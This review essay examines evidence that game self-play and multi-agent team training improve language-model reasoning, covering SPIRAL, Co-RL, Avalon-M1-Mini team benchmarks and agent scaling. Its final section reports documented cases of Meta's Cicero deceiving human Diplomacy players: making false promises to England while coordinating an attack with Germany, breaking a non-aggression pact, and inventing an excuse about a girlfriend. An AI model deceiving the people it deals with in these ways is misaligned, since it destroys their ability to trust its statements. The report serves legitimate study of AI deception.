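Liu and colleagues propose that playing games teaches habits of thought that also help with mathematics: breaking a problem down, calculating expected values and checking cases one by one. Kuhn Poker gives plenty of practice at the last two. For example, a player who has a Jack and faces a bet can find the right move by comparing folding, which loses one chip, with calling, which always loses two.

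They measured the habits as follows:

1. They collected written reasoning from 290 poker games, mostly wins, and 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems. These came from the start of training, update 128 and update 400.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to find recurring patterns in a sample without telling it what to look for. It found case-by-case analysis, expected value calculation and pattern recognition. Pattern recognition takes the place of breaking problems down, which the paper's summary lists instead.
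3. GPT-4.1 then marked every piece of reasoning that clearly contained each pattern, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand.

| Pattern | Share of games at the end | Share of mathematics solutions at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case analysis | 72% | 71% |
| Expected value calculation | 78% | 28% |
| Pattern recognition | 35% | 45% |

Liu and colleagues call the first row near-perfect transfer because the two percentages are almost equal, but a model that already checked cases in 71% of its mathematics solutions before playing any poker would get the same result. Growth from the start of training is more informative. The use of expected values rose from 15% to 78% in games and from 12% to 28% in mathematics, so this habit did become more common outside the games.

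It is less clear that the habits caused the higher scores, because GPT-4.1 was looking for the form of an argument and not for whether it was correct. Two of the three mathematics examples printed in the paper contain errors. One solves this equation for whole numbers m and n:

m² + 2·3ⁿ = m(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)

One written solution works through n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, then ends with the claim that the equation has no solutions when n is 4 or more. But n = 5 and m = 9 is a solution, since 81 + 486 and 9 × 63 both equal 567. The other calculates the average of a product BC over all arrangements of six numbers by multiplying the average of B by the average of C. This would be valid if B and C were independent, but they aren't, because an arrangement uses each number only once.

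A better test would apply the same classification to the models trained by imitation and those trained against Gemini. If these patterns explain the transfer, they should appear less often in the mathematical reasoning of models that gained less.

### Formatting and answer length

Base models lose many marks for faults unrelated to reasoning, such as failing to give a final answer that the marking program can read. Training on any task that punishes invalid answers could fix this. Liu and colleagues list format as one of three reasons for transfer. They suggest that the model practises reasoning before answering in games, then reuses that structure in mathematics.

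Octothinker's scores fit this explanation. Before training, it scored 22.1% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would average 25%. Self-play raised its score to 33.8% on GPQA and from 30.8% to 49.3% on MMLU-Pro. These two tests account for almost half of the model's total gain. On MATH500 it gained only 3 points.

Formatting can't easily explain all of the improvement, though. Only the base models received worked examples in their prompts, which should have helped them with the format. Models that had already learned to answer questions properly also still improved by 1 to 2 points. Those gains may be the best estimate of what self-play adds once formatting is no longer a problem, but they are hard to distinguish from noise.

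Longer answers are a weaker explanation, because the model's average reasoning per move fell from 4,061 tokens to 2,032 over 400 updates. This count covers only the games, so the model's mathematics answers could still have become longer.

### Rewards that carry little information

Qwen models sometimes improve at mathematics when trained with rewards that have nothing to do with correctness. Liu and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that proposed GRPO, who found that random rewards were enough to raise scores. A Qwen model's higher score after training on poker therefore doesn't prove that it learned anything from the game.

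The results for other models partly answer this objection. Octothinker is built from a Llama model, and it still gained 8 points. But its developers had given it a large amount of extra mathematics training, which may have made it respond to reinforcement learning as Qwen does. The ordinary Llama model gained only 2 points.

More evidence on the difference between the two families comes from Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, who compared several ways of training on mathematics problems without an answer key. One existing method, RENT, rewards a model simply for being more certain of each token it writes. These are the changes in average score over seven tests of mathematics, programming and science:

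| Model | Reward for certainty | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.8 | +5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.3 | +7.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.1 | +4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.0 | +2.4 |

The larger Qwen model got most of the benefit of training on correct answers without seeing any, while the Llama models got none. Unlike a random reward, certainty gives some information about correctness, because models tend to be more certain when they are right. The comparison also can't separate the effect of model family from that of earlier training, since the Qwen models were base models and the Llama models had instruction training. Even so, it shows that a Qwen base model improves easily, so a large gain on such a model is weak evidence about the particular training that produced it.

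A control for SPIRAL would keep the poker games but decide each winner by a coin toss. If the mathematics score still rose by 9 points, neither strategy nor competition could be the cause.

### What a second model adds

Yang and colleagues also provide a more direct comparison between learning alone and learning with a partner. They trained pairs of models on mathematics problems, with each model's reward depending on the other:

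1. Both models write 12 solutions to the same problem, without seeing each other's work.
2. The most common final answer from each model becomes the answer key for the other.
3. A solution earns 1 if it matches the partner's most common answer and 0 otherwise.
4. Each model updates its own weights using GRPO.

In the single-model version, called TTRL, each model uses its own most common answer as the answer key, so training reinforces the answer it already gives most often. Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified case with one right answer and one wrong answer. A model that trains alone moves towards certainty in the right answer if its starting probability of giving that answer is above one half, and towards certainty in the wrong one if it is below. When two models train together and learn at the same rate, both move towards the right answer if their starting probabilities of giving it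 add up to more than 1.

Suppose one model gives the right answer 90% of the time on half of the problems and 20% of the time on the rest, and its partner has the opposite strengths. Both average 55% at the start. Each would fall to 50% if it trained alone, because it would get worse on its weak half. If they trained together, both would reach 100%, because 0.9 + 0.2 is more than 1 on every problem. In practice, wrong answers vary, so the right answer can be the most common one even when its probability is well below one half, which makes training alone less harmful than in this example.

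| Model | Before | Own answer key | Partner's answer key | Correct answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

The average gain was 3.9 points for learning alone and 5.8 for learning with a partner, so the partner accounted for about a third of the improvement. That share includes some benefit from rewording the questions for one model in each pair. Training a pair takes as much computation as training both models separately, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference.

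These models were tested alone, and each gained something from a partner that it could not get on its own. But the partner only supplied an answer key. The models never exchanged messages or had to predict each other's behaviour, so the result does not show that strategy or teamwork improves reasoning.

Partners from different model families helped more than partners from the same one. By the end of training, the two models' most common answers matched on 79.8% of problems for same-family pairs and 68.4% for cross-family pairs. Across twelve runs, pairs that disagreed more also gained more over TTRL. In SPIRAL, the two players share all their weights, so they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter less in a game, because the rules determine the winner regardless of what the players believe.

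### Comparison with ordinary mathematics training

If games develop reasoning that ordinary training misses, then combining the two should work much better than either alone. Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base, using about 12,000 mathematics problems with known answers for the single-task training:

| Training | Average over 8 benchmarks | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | |
| Self-play only | 44.5 | 10.5 |
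| Mathematics only | 46.0 | 12.0 |
| Self-play, then mathematics | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Mathematics, then self-play | 48.1 | 14.1 |

Self-play on just three simple games came within 1.5 points of training on actual mathematics, but combining the two added little. If they had taught entirely separate skills, doing both might have raised the score by as much as 22.5 points in total. Playing the games first added only half a point to the result of mathematics training alone, and playing them afterwards added 2.1. Some of that 2.1 could also come from longer training, since no comparison model spent the extra updates on more mathematics.

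The overlap suggests that both kinds of training mostly draw out abilities the base model already has, and so does the range of subjects that improved. Poker can't teach a model chemistry or law, so a model that does better on MMLU-Pro after poker training must be making better use of what it learned from text. Users still benefit, but the gains should run out once other training has drawn out the same abilities, which would explain why models that had already had such training gained so little.

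A further test of this would be to give the base model and the trained model a hundred attempts each at every problem. If both solved the same problems, self-play would have made good answers more frequent without making any new ones possible.

Liu and colleagues tested models with up to eight billion parameters. Frontier models receive far more single-task training than any model in these experiments did, so the 1 to 2 points gained by the already-trained models are probably a better guide to what simple games would add to frontier models than the 10 points gained by base models.

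### The record of earlier game-playing systems

Self-play has long produced systems that excel at one game and can do nothing else. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s, and DeepMind's programs later learned Go and chess. Brown's poker programs beat strong human players but could not have solved a school algebra problem. The narrowness of these systems is evidence against the idea that strategic play teaches general reasoning.

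The usual explanation for why Go programs did not get better at other tasks is that they had no way to apply their skill elsewhere. A Go program starts with random weights, reads board positions and outputs moves. A language model has already learned about subjects such as mathematics and science, and it writes out its reasoning about poker in the same language it uses for algebra. A habit that helps it win games can therefore appear in its other work.

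This reply explains why transfer is possible now when it wasn't before. It also implies that transfer is due mostly to the text the model learned from, since the same games taught nothing general to systems trained without that text.

Two of the SPIRAL experiments by Liu and colleagues show that a language model can learn a game without improving at other tasks. The version trained without baselines kept learning to play even as its mathematics score collapsed and its general reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%. The model trained against Gemini learned to beat its opponent but ended up worse at mathematics than before training. Winning more games is therefore not enough for transfer. The game also has to reward the kind of written reasoning that other tasks need, and it may stop doing so once a model can win without that reasoning.

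### MARSHAL's gains inside a team

Yuan and colleagues' MARSHAL, which adds a cooperative card game to self-play, is often cited alongside SPIRAL as evidence of transfer. It reports gains of up to 10.0% on AIME and 7.6% on GPQA, measured with the trained model inside a multi-agent system, where several agents contribute to an answer. The model may have become better at reasoning, or only better at using other agents' output. The gains therefore support a claim about team performance but don't show that the model improved when working alone.

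They are also the largest gains among several results, and AIME has only 30 problems, so 10 points is three problems. If a system has an even chance of solving each one, its score on a single attempt has a standard deviation of about 9 points.

### Avalon-M1-Mini working alone

Avalon-M1-Mini is a much larger model, and it trained with teammates on realistic work instead of simple games. Zarov and colleagues compared it with Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA built from the same base model. When each model worked alone, Avalon-M1-Mini scored higher on 17 of 18 benchmarks. The exception was AIME 2025, where it scored 91.1% and Nemotron scored 92.2%.

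| Benchmark | Avalon-M1-Mini, alone | Nemotron 3 Super, alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, average of three years | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| GPQA | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 24.4% | 14.0% |
| FrontierScience | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| FrontierFinance | 38.1% | 26.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 34.8% |
| ProgramBench (software) | 30.6% | 13.1% |

The lead averaged 8.6 points across the 16 benchmarks with percentage scores, so a model can spend most of its training in teams and still be strong when it works alone.

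The two models also had different starting examples and training tasks, so comparing them does not show that training with teammates made Avalon-M1-Mini stronger. Its leads are large in finance, science and software, which made up much of its training, and small on AIME and GPQA. This is the pattern we would expect if the choice of tasks mattered most. Its large lead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, fits this explanation less well.

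The test conditions also differed. Avalon-M1-Mini ran in the harness it had trained in, while Nemotron ran in a different one, OpenCode. Zarov and colleagues chose OpenCode because Nemotron scored higher there than as a single agent in their own harness. That choice favoured Nemotron, but Nemotron had not trained in either harness as much as Avalon-M1-Mini had trained in its own.

Avalon-M1-Mini also worked alone in a fifth of its training rollouts. That comes to at least 128,000 solo attempts, enough for a substantial single-task training run. Some or all of the improvement in its solo work could have come from these attempts.

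Separating the effect of teamwork from that of the tasks would require a run that Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power for, in which a second model with the same base, starting examples and environments trains entirely alone. The solo model would also need the same deadlines and total number of tokens, since a team of nine processes far more text per episode than one agent does. If it matched Avalon-M1-Mini on these benchmarks, the tasks would explain the improvement. If Avalon-M1-Mini scored higher, that would be the first good evidence that working with others had taught a model of this size to reason better by itself.

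## What a trained team adds over one agent with the same compute

A team of nine agents can outscore one agent simply because it writes more tokens or makes more attempts. For example, an agent that solves a problem one time in five will solve it at least once in eight independent attempts 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83% of the time. A fair test of teamwork therefore needs three rivals to the team. Zarov and colleagues compared Avalon-M1-Mini's teams with all three:

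1. One agent works as it normally would. This shows whether a team helps at all.
2. One agent has to write as many tokens as the eight-hire team did. If it tries to submit earlier, the harness refuses and tells it to keep improving its answer. This "extended thinking" shows how much of the gain comes from extra computation.
3. Eight agents attempt the whole task separately, without communicating. Another copy of the model reads their answers and traces, then submits one answer. This shows how much comes from having more attempts.

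The last of these depends on the selector. If one of the eight answers is right but the selector picks a wrong one, the independent agents get no credit.

### Olympiad proofs

IMO-ProofBench-Advanced tests mathematical proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It produced one of the largest gains from teamwork:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 23.8% |
| One agent with extended thinking | 38.8% |
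| Eight independent agents and a selector | 34.8% |
| Team with up to two hires | 43.7% |
| Team with up to four hires | 45.2% |
| Team with up to eight hires | 39.0% |

The eight-hire team beat the single agent by 15.2 points, but extended thinking gained 15.0, so extra tokens can explain almost all of the improvement. The team beat independent agents by 4.2 points, a larger lead than its 0.2 points over extended thinking.

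The four-hire team is better evidence for teamwork because it beat extended thinking by 6.4 points, even though the single agent had to write as much as the larger team. However, picking the best of three team sizes after seeing the scores exaggerates the advantage, so Zarov and colleagues use the eight-hire team in their main comparisons.

### Fourteen benchmarks

Zarov and colleagues ran all the rivals on 14 benchmarks. Their published scores give these averages:

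| Setup | Average score | Gain over one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2% | |
| One agent with extended thinking | 55.9% | 3.7 |
| Eight independent agents and a selector | 55.5% | 3.3 |
| Team with up to two hires | 56.7% | 4.5 |
| Team with up to four hires | 57.2% | 5.0 |
| Team with up to eight hires | 56.3% | 4.1 |

Counting two more benchmarks that have no extended-thinking or independent runs, the eight-hire team beats the single agent on 12 of 16, by the average of 3.6 points mentioned earlier. A result this consistent would be unlikely if teams made no difference (p = 0.03).

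Zarov and colleagues calculate that extended thinking recovers about four fifths of the team's gain on the 11 benchmarks where the team beat the single agent. This figure favours the team because it leaves out the team's losses. Across all 14 benchmarks, extended thinking recovers about nine tenths of the gain.

Some differences on individual benchmarks are larger than the averages. On JobBench, a set of professional tasks, the eight-hire team scored 37.0%, compared with 33.0% for extended thinking and 25.2% for independent agents. The team also led independent agents by 7.0 points on DRACO-Internal, which tests deep research. Zarov and colleagues attribute these leads to work that agents have to divide or combine.

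Independent agents scored 7.8 points higher than the team on BrowseComp-Internal, a set of difficult searches. Often at least one of the eight searches finds the answer, and the selector can pick it out. Extended thinking scored 5.9 points higher than the team on HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions.

The team and the single agent are matched only approximately on compute, because the comparison counts just the tokens that agents write. Each team member also has to read its own instructions and its teammates' messages, so the team probably used more compute than this count reflects.

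Extended thinking is also at a disadvantage. It took 132 minutes per olympiad problem on a clock that allows 50 written tokens per second. That is up to 396,000 tokens, about three times what fits in the model's context. The agent had to rely on summaries of its earlier work, so it lost much of the advantage that Brown sees in giving one agent the whole problem. Avalon-M1-Mini had also trained under deadlines, which give a model little practice at improving an answer it is ready to submit.

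### Similar scores in a third of the time

Teams have a much clearer advantage in speed. Zarov and colleagues measure speed by derived latency, which they calculate from each agent's own clock. When the CEO hires a specialist, the specialist's clock starts at the current time on the CEO's clock. For independent agents, derived latency is the time taken by the slowest attempt plus the time taken by the selector.

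Over 12 benchmarks, extended thinking took about three times as long as the eight-hire team. The team needed 48 minutes per olympiad problem, compared with 132 for extended thinking, and 46 minutes on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs, compared with 187. Extended thinking generates its tokens one after another, while on most benchmarks only 26% to 50% of the team's tokens were on its longest chain of dependent work.

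Independent agents took about 1.8 times as long as the team, although they also worked in parallel. Each had to do the whole task, and the selector couldn't start until the slowest had finished.

The team was not usually faster than one agent working normally. On 11 of the 12 benchmarks, it wrote four to eight times as many tokens and took 0.7 to 2.6 times as long. On HealthBench, where a single agent finishes quickly, hiring and coordination made the team three times slower. Derived latency assumes that every agent can run at full speed at once, so any speedup depends on having enough processors.

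Two further experiments tested how the advantage changes with time. In the first, a single agent and a team of up to eight hired specialists had 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to research each DRACO question. When time ran out, the harness dismissed the specialists, and the CEO wrote the final report from their notes, with no time limit. The team did worse than the single agent only in the 3-minute test, where hiring and planning used up much of the time.

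The second experiment ran for up to 12 hours on 49 research and engineering tasks from EdgeBench, with four runs per task at each team size. The single agent improved fastest at first, but teams with two and four hires overtook it after about 0.4 hours. By the end, those teams had reached 19.2% and 19.8%, compared with 18.5% for the single agent and 18.1% for the eight-hire team. These differences are small, and Zarov and colleagues advise caution about their size and the time of the crossover.

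### Coding

Avalon-M1-Mini's larger teams didn't help with coding:

| Benchmark | One agent | Two hires | Four hires | Eight hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (Hard) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| ProgramBench | 30.6% | 31.8% | 31.1% | 31.2% |

The eight-hire team lost by only a few tasks on each benchmark. The SWE-Bench Pro scores are consistent with 51 attempts, which would mean the team solved 12 tasks and the single agent solved 14. The Terminal-Bench scores are consistent with 89 attempts, with 37 solved by the team and 43 by the single agent. If the two sets of attempts were independent, the Terminal-Bench gap would be less than one standard error. These results give no sign that eight specialists improve coding, but they don't establish that teams make it worse.

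A plausible reason teams struggle here is that their agents' work is too interdependent. Zarov and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation, which advises against using subagents when a task needs frequent changes to shared files or other shared state. They also cite Anthropic's view that most coding has too many dependencies between agents to suit teams yet.

Other developers have had better results. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares teams with single agents on 172 ProgramBench tasks, which involve building whole programs. With a one-hour deadline, teams scored 13.6% and single agents 12.8%. With eight hours, teams scored 30.0% and single agents 20.4%. On FrontierSWE v2, another coding benchmark, teams reached 32.9% after 20 hours and single agents 28.2%.

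DeepSeek had trained this model with a team reward, so the results are encouraging for team training. But the team and the single agent had the same amount of time rather than the same number of tokens. DeepSeek also compared its best observed team setup with its best available single-agent setup, which favours whichever type of setup had more variants tested.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) also reports that teams built on OpenAI's Sol scored higher than one agent on ProgramBench, especially on easy tasks, but cost more and took longer. A lead agent created four to five workers on average.

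### Teams without training in the harness

Avalon's training may matter because not every model uses a team well. The same harness lowered the scores of Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small on 12 of 16 benchmarks each. Nemotron scored an average of 2.7 points lower as an eight-hire team than as a single agent, and Inkling Small, a larger model that learned partly by imitating a teacher, scored 5.2 points lower.

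Zarov and colleagues caution that these models may have struggled with unfamiliar tools rather than with teamwork. Avalon-M1-Mini had used the harness's tools throughout its training. A test in a harness that none of the models had seen would distinguish between the two explanations.

The before-and-after gain reported earlier is an average over all team sizes, including an agent working alone, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning widened the team's lead over a single agent. A more informative comparison would be the gap between the eight-hire team and the single agent before and after training.

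In other harnesses, models without team training sometimes gain nothing from working as a team and sometimes gain a lot. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares one agent with a three-role team on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation. The model's weights stayed fixed, and a search improved each side's setup. With the same number of model calls, the team completed two more of the 134 test tasks (1.5 percentage points), a difference well within noise. When the team could use two to three times as much computation, both sides had a success rate of 73.9%.

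*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) shows how easily a second attempt can look like teamwork. Three setups used 12 agent-hours each on a machine learning task, classifying the nodes of a graph:

| Setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent for 12 hours | 52.7 |
| Team of two for 6 hours | 57.4 |
| Better of two independent agents, 6 hours each | 57.6 |

The team clearly beat the single agent, but sharing added nothing beyond the benefit of a second attempt. A single agent's score barely rose between hour 6 and hour 12, from 52.0 to 52.7, while scores varied between agents with a standard deviation of about 10.5 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the better of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations, or 5.9 points, above the mean. Adding this to the hour-6 score predicts 57.9, close to the measured 57.6.

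With more attempts, this variation can even favour independent agents. 120 agent-hours is enough to run either 20 independent agents or ten teams of two. The bell curves predict a best score of 71.6 for the agents and 69.8 for the teams, because team scores vary less. In the experiment, the best score was 75.5 for the teams and 71.4 for the agents, but the teams' figure is the highest from only ten runs.

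Kim and colleagues (2026), cited by Zarov and colleagues, tested five ways of arranging agents across 260 configurations with the same tools and compute. They found that the gain from coordination shrinks as the single agent gets stronger. This may be partly because a team can add at most 10 percentage points when a single agent already succeeds 90% of the time.

Avalon-M1-Mini is an exception to this pattern. It is stronger than Nemotron 3 Super when working alone, yet the team harness improves its performance and worsens Nemotron's. Training in the harness is a likely reason, but this comparison covers only two models.

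### When sharing discoveries helps

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that communication can help agents more than extra attempts alone. Researchers from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley gave identical agents the same task, a shared folder and a log that all of them could read, but no leader or fixed roles. Each agent had to claim a different approach, post its results with evidence, and adopt a teammate's approach only if it was clearly better.

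The researchers used existing models without training them as a team. They compared each team with the best result from the same number of independent agents. This is a harder test than Avalon's because it assumes that the best independent result can always be identified.

Their first test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with six to ten levels and no instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved these shares of the 25 games:

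| Number of agents | Best of the independent agents | Communicating team |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% |

Matching the team of three took 13 independent agents, and matching the team of five took 33. The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents, so part of their gain could come from extra computation. But the 33 independent agents used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team of five to reach the same success rate.

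Most of this gain comes from two games, FT09 and LP85. On FT09, success rose from 39.9% for the best of five independent agents to 100% for the team. On LP85, no agent succeeded in 64 solo attempts, but the team of five solved it in 65% of 20 trials. Bad luck in the solo attempts is unlikely to explain this difference, because even if one agent's true success rate were 4.6%, about the highest rate consistent with 64 failures, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only 21% of the time.

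A single agent still did worse than the team when Park and colleagues gave it five times the normal allowance of moves, as many as the whole team had. On LP85, the single agent never passed any level in more than 10% of trials, while the team still succeeded 90% of the time at level 5.

But when five agents had to split one agent's normal allowance, the team did worse than the single agent. Each agent apparently needs enough moves to find something worth sharing.

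Teams also did better on research tasks that ran for hours or days. In one, agents wrote a program to pack irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. Park and colleagues ran 60 single agents and 20 teams of three for three hours each, so both groups had the same number of agent-hours. The best team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best single agent and 0.894 for the best published result.

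The winning team's log shows how its members built on each other's work:

1. The first agent noticed that placing every tile as low as possible left gaps that no later tile could fill. It proposed choosing positions where a tile touches more occupied cells, but its own program was slow and barely improved the score.
2. The second agent read the proposal and wrote a faster version without looking at the first agent's code. It then tested every rotation and reflection of each tile, which took the score past 0.90.
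3. The third agent counted contact with the walls of the box as well, and further refinements brought the score to 0.945.

In another task, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to write the smallest program they could that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The team wrote a 1,957-byte program, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best known human solution. The team trailed for about the first hour. OpenAI may have trained this model with other agents, so team training could account for some of the result.

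These tasks all have a reliable score, so agents can judge whether a teammate's idea is worth adopting. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where feedback is less reliable, a team of two did no better than the best of two independent agents. Without a reliable score, agents may abandon a strong solution for a weaker one.

The game results may not carry over to stronger models. Park and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 partly because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily, which leaves little for a team to add.

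### From a hundred agents to ten thousand

Anthropic tested much larger teams for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5, giving 24-hour tasks to teams of one to 100 agents. Understanding AI reports that going from one agent to 10 brought the biggest improvement, with much smaller gains after that. With two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. It is unclear whether Anthropic had trained the model for teamwork.

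Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has estimated how quickly such gains diminish. He uses a formula that economists apply to human teams:

speed-up = N^λ

N is the number of agents, and λ measures how well the work divides. If λ is 1, doubling the team halves the time. If λ is 0, more agents make no difference. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, similar to economists' estimates for people. The total work, measured in agent-hours, rises by N divided by the speed-up:

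| Agents | Speed-up | Total work compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 100 | 10 to 25 times | 4 to 10 times |
| 10,000 | 100 to 631 times | 16 to 100 times |

Avalon's results are roughly consistent with the bottom of Ord's range. Its eight-hire team, which has up to nine agents, was about three times as fast as extended thinking at a similar score, and 9^0.5 = 3. But the formula applies only if one agent would eventually finish the task, so it can't describe what the team added on a game like LP85, where the single agent remained stuck.

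OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, is the largest case so far. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had solved the problem. The group that produced the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and agents could message others in their group. According to Zarov and colleagues, the researchers also helped coordinate the work by choosing which version of the problem each group tackled and passing insights between groups.

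The proof is eligible for one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prizes, but the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. It is therefore too early for the institute to have confirmed the result.

The case provides little evidence about what teamwork added, because OpenAI never tried the problem with a single agent. Matching the computation would be impractical, since one agent writing at the same speed as each team member would need about 100 years to produce the 130 billion tokens that the team produced in 88 hours.

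Brown said the multi-agent approach deserved less than 10% of the credit. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but he works on OpenAI's multi-agent systems and has no obvious reason to play them down. Understanding AI suggests he may mean that one copy of the model would have found the proof eventually.

If Ord's formula held for a different model and a team this large, one agent would need roughly one to six years to do that. It would then be far more efficient than the team but too slow to be useful, which is the reason Brown gave Patel for using teams.

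Brown also had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. By the same formula, 1,000 agents would have taken 12 to 18 days instead of less than four, and used a third to a half as many tokens. OpenAI didn't run that comparison because of the cost.

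## Negotiation, bluffing and trust when aims differ

Avalon's specialists all have the same reward and run on the same weights, but a customer, a supplier's agent or a player in another company's game is neither a copy of the model nor a pure opponent. An agent dealing with them has to predict what they will do, choose what to tell them and judge how far to believe them. Practice against copies of itself may not prepare it for any of this.

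### Conventions that strangers cannot follow

In the card game Hanabi, one pair of agents might use the hint "this card is red" to mean "play this now", while another pair might use it to mean "keep this for later". Both conventions can work well, so training reinforces whichever one a pair happens to start using. If an agent from the first pair then plays with an agent from the second, its new partner will misread its hints.

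These mismatches become more likely as the number of conventions grows. Suppose good play requires five conventions, each with two equally good versions. Two agents from separate training runs would agree on all five with a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, even if each plays perfectly with its own partner. In 2020, Hu and colleagues showed that Hanabi agents could do very well with their training partners but badly with agents from other runs of the same algorithm.

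Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that in games involving cooperation, even unlimited computing power doesn't guarantee that self-play will find a policy that works well with people. Some of them had earlier used self-play to train an agent for a version of the board game Diplomacy without messages. The agent was superhuman in two-player games but did poorly in games with several people, because it hadn't learned the norms human allies expect. The paper also cites negotiation experiments in which agents trained through self-play succeeded at their task in a language people couldn't understand.

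### How Cicero planned and negotiated

Bakhtin and colleagues built Cicero, Meta's program for the full version of Diplomacy, to benefit from self-play while staying close to how humans play. Noam Brown helped design it before he moved to OpenAI.

Seven players compete for territory on a map. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their moves at the same time. Nobody has to keep a promise. Players can help each other's units advance, so alliances are valuable, but only one player can win outright.

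Cicero combines a planner with a language model. A turn goes like this:

1. A model trained on human games reads the board and the conversations, and estimates how likely each player is to make each move.
2. The planner adjusts these estimates to account for how good each move is for the player making it.
3. Cicero picks its own best move against the predicted moves of the others.
4. The language model receives this move, along with a move that Cicero would like the recipient to make, and writes a message that fits both. The designers call this pair of planned moves an "intent".
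5. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would weaken Cicero's position.
6. Cicero repeats the process whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest choice when the turn ends.

The planner's main formula, used in step 2, is:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here a is a possible move, π(a) is the probability the planner gives it, and τ(a) is the probability the model of human play gives it. Q(a) is the move's expected value to the player, given what the others will probably do. The constant λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. The symbol ∝ means the program scales the results so that they add up to 1.

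For example, suppose people in some position hold their ground 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, but attacking is worth 0.5 and holding is worth 0.3:

| λ | Predicted chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% |

With a large λ, the planner predicts that the player will act like a typical human, and with a small λ, that the player will choose the better move. A move that humans never make has a τ of zero, so its probability stays at zero however valuable it is.

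Each player's best move depends on what the others do, so the planner recalculates Q against the latest predictions and averages the results over many rounds. The values come from self-play with the same pull towards human behaviour. Cicero uses a much smaller λ of 0.003 when it chooses its own move. It then needs a value advantage of only 0.003 × ln(100) = 0.014 to prefer a move that humans make a hundred times less often than another.

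Conversation affects the plan through τ. In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposes ending a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance of an English retreat and withdraws its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its armies on the coast. If England agrees but demands that France leave two territories undefended, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

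Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and came second among the 19 who played at least five. Each negotiation lasted five minutes, which may have helped Cicero because players had little time to notice odd messages.

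### Whether Cicero deceived other players

Bakhtin and colleagues tried to make Cicero honest by tying its messages to its plans. This required training examples that linked each human message to the moves it implied. Because some players lied, the moves they went on to make couldn't serve as labels. The researchers therefore trained a separate model on turns where a classifier judged that the player had told the truth, and used that model to label the messages. During a game, Cicero based its messages on the move it currently intended to play.

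They concluded that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Peter Park, a postdoctoral fellow at MIT, told Courthouse News that this sentence stood out to him when he read the paper. He and his colleagues went through Cicero's games and published several counterexamples in *AI Deception* (2023):

- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and once England believed this, it told Germany that they were ready to attack.
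- Also as France, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.
- After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where it had been. Cicero wrote that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

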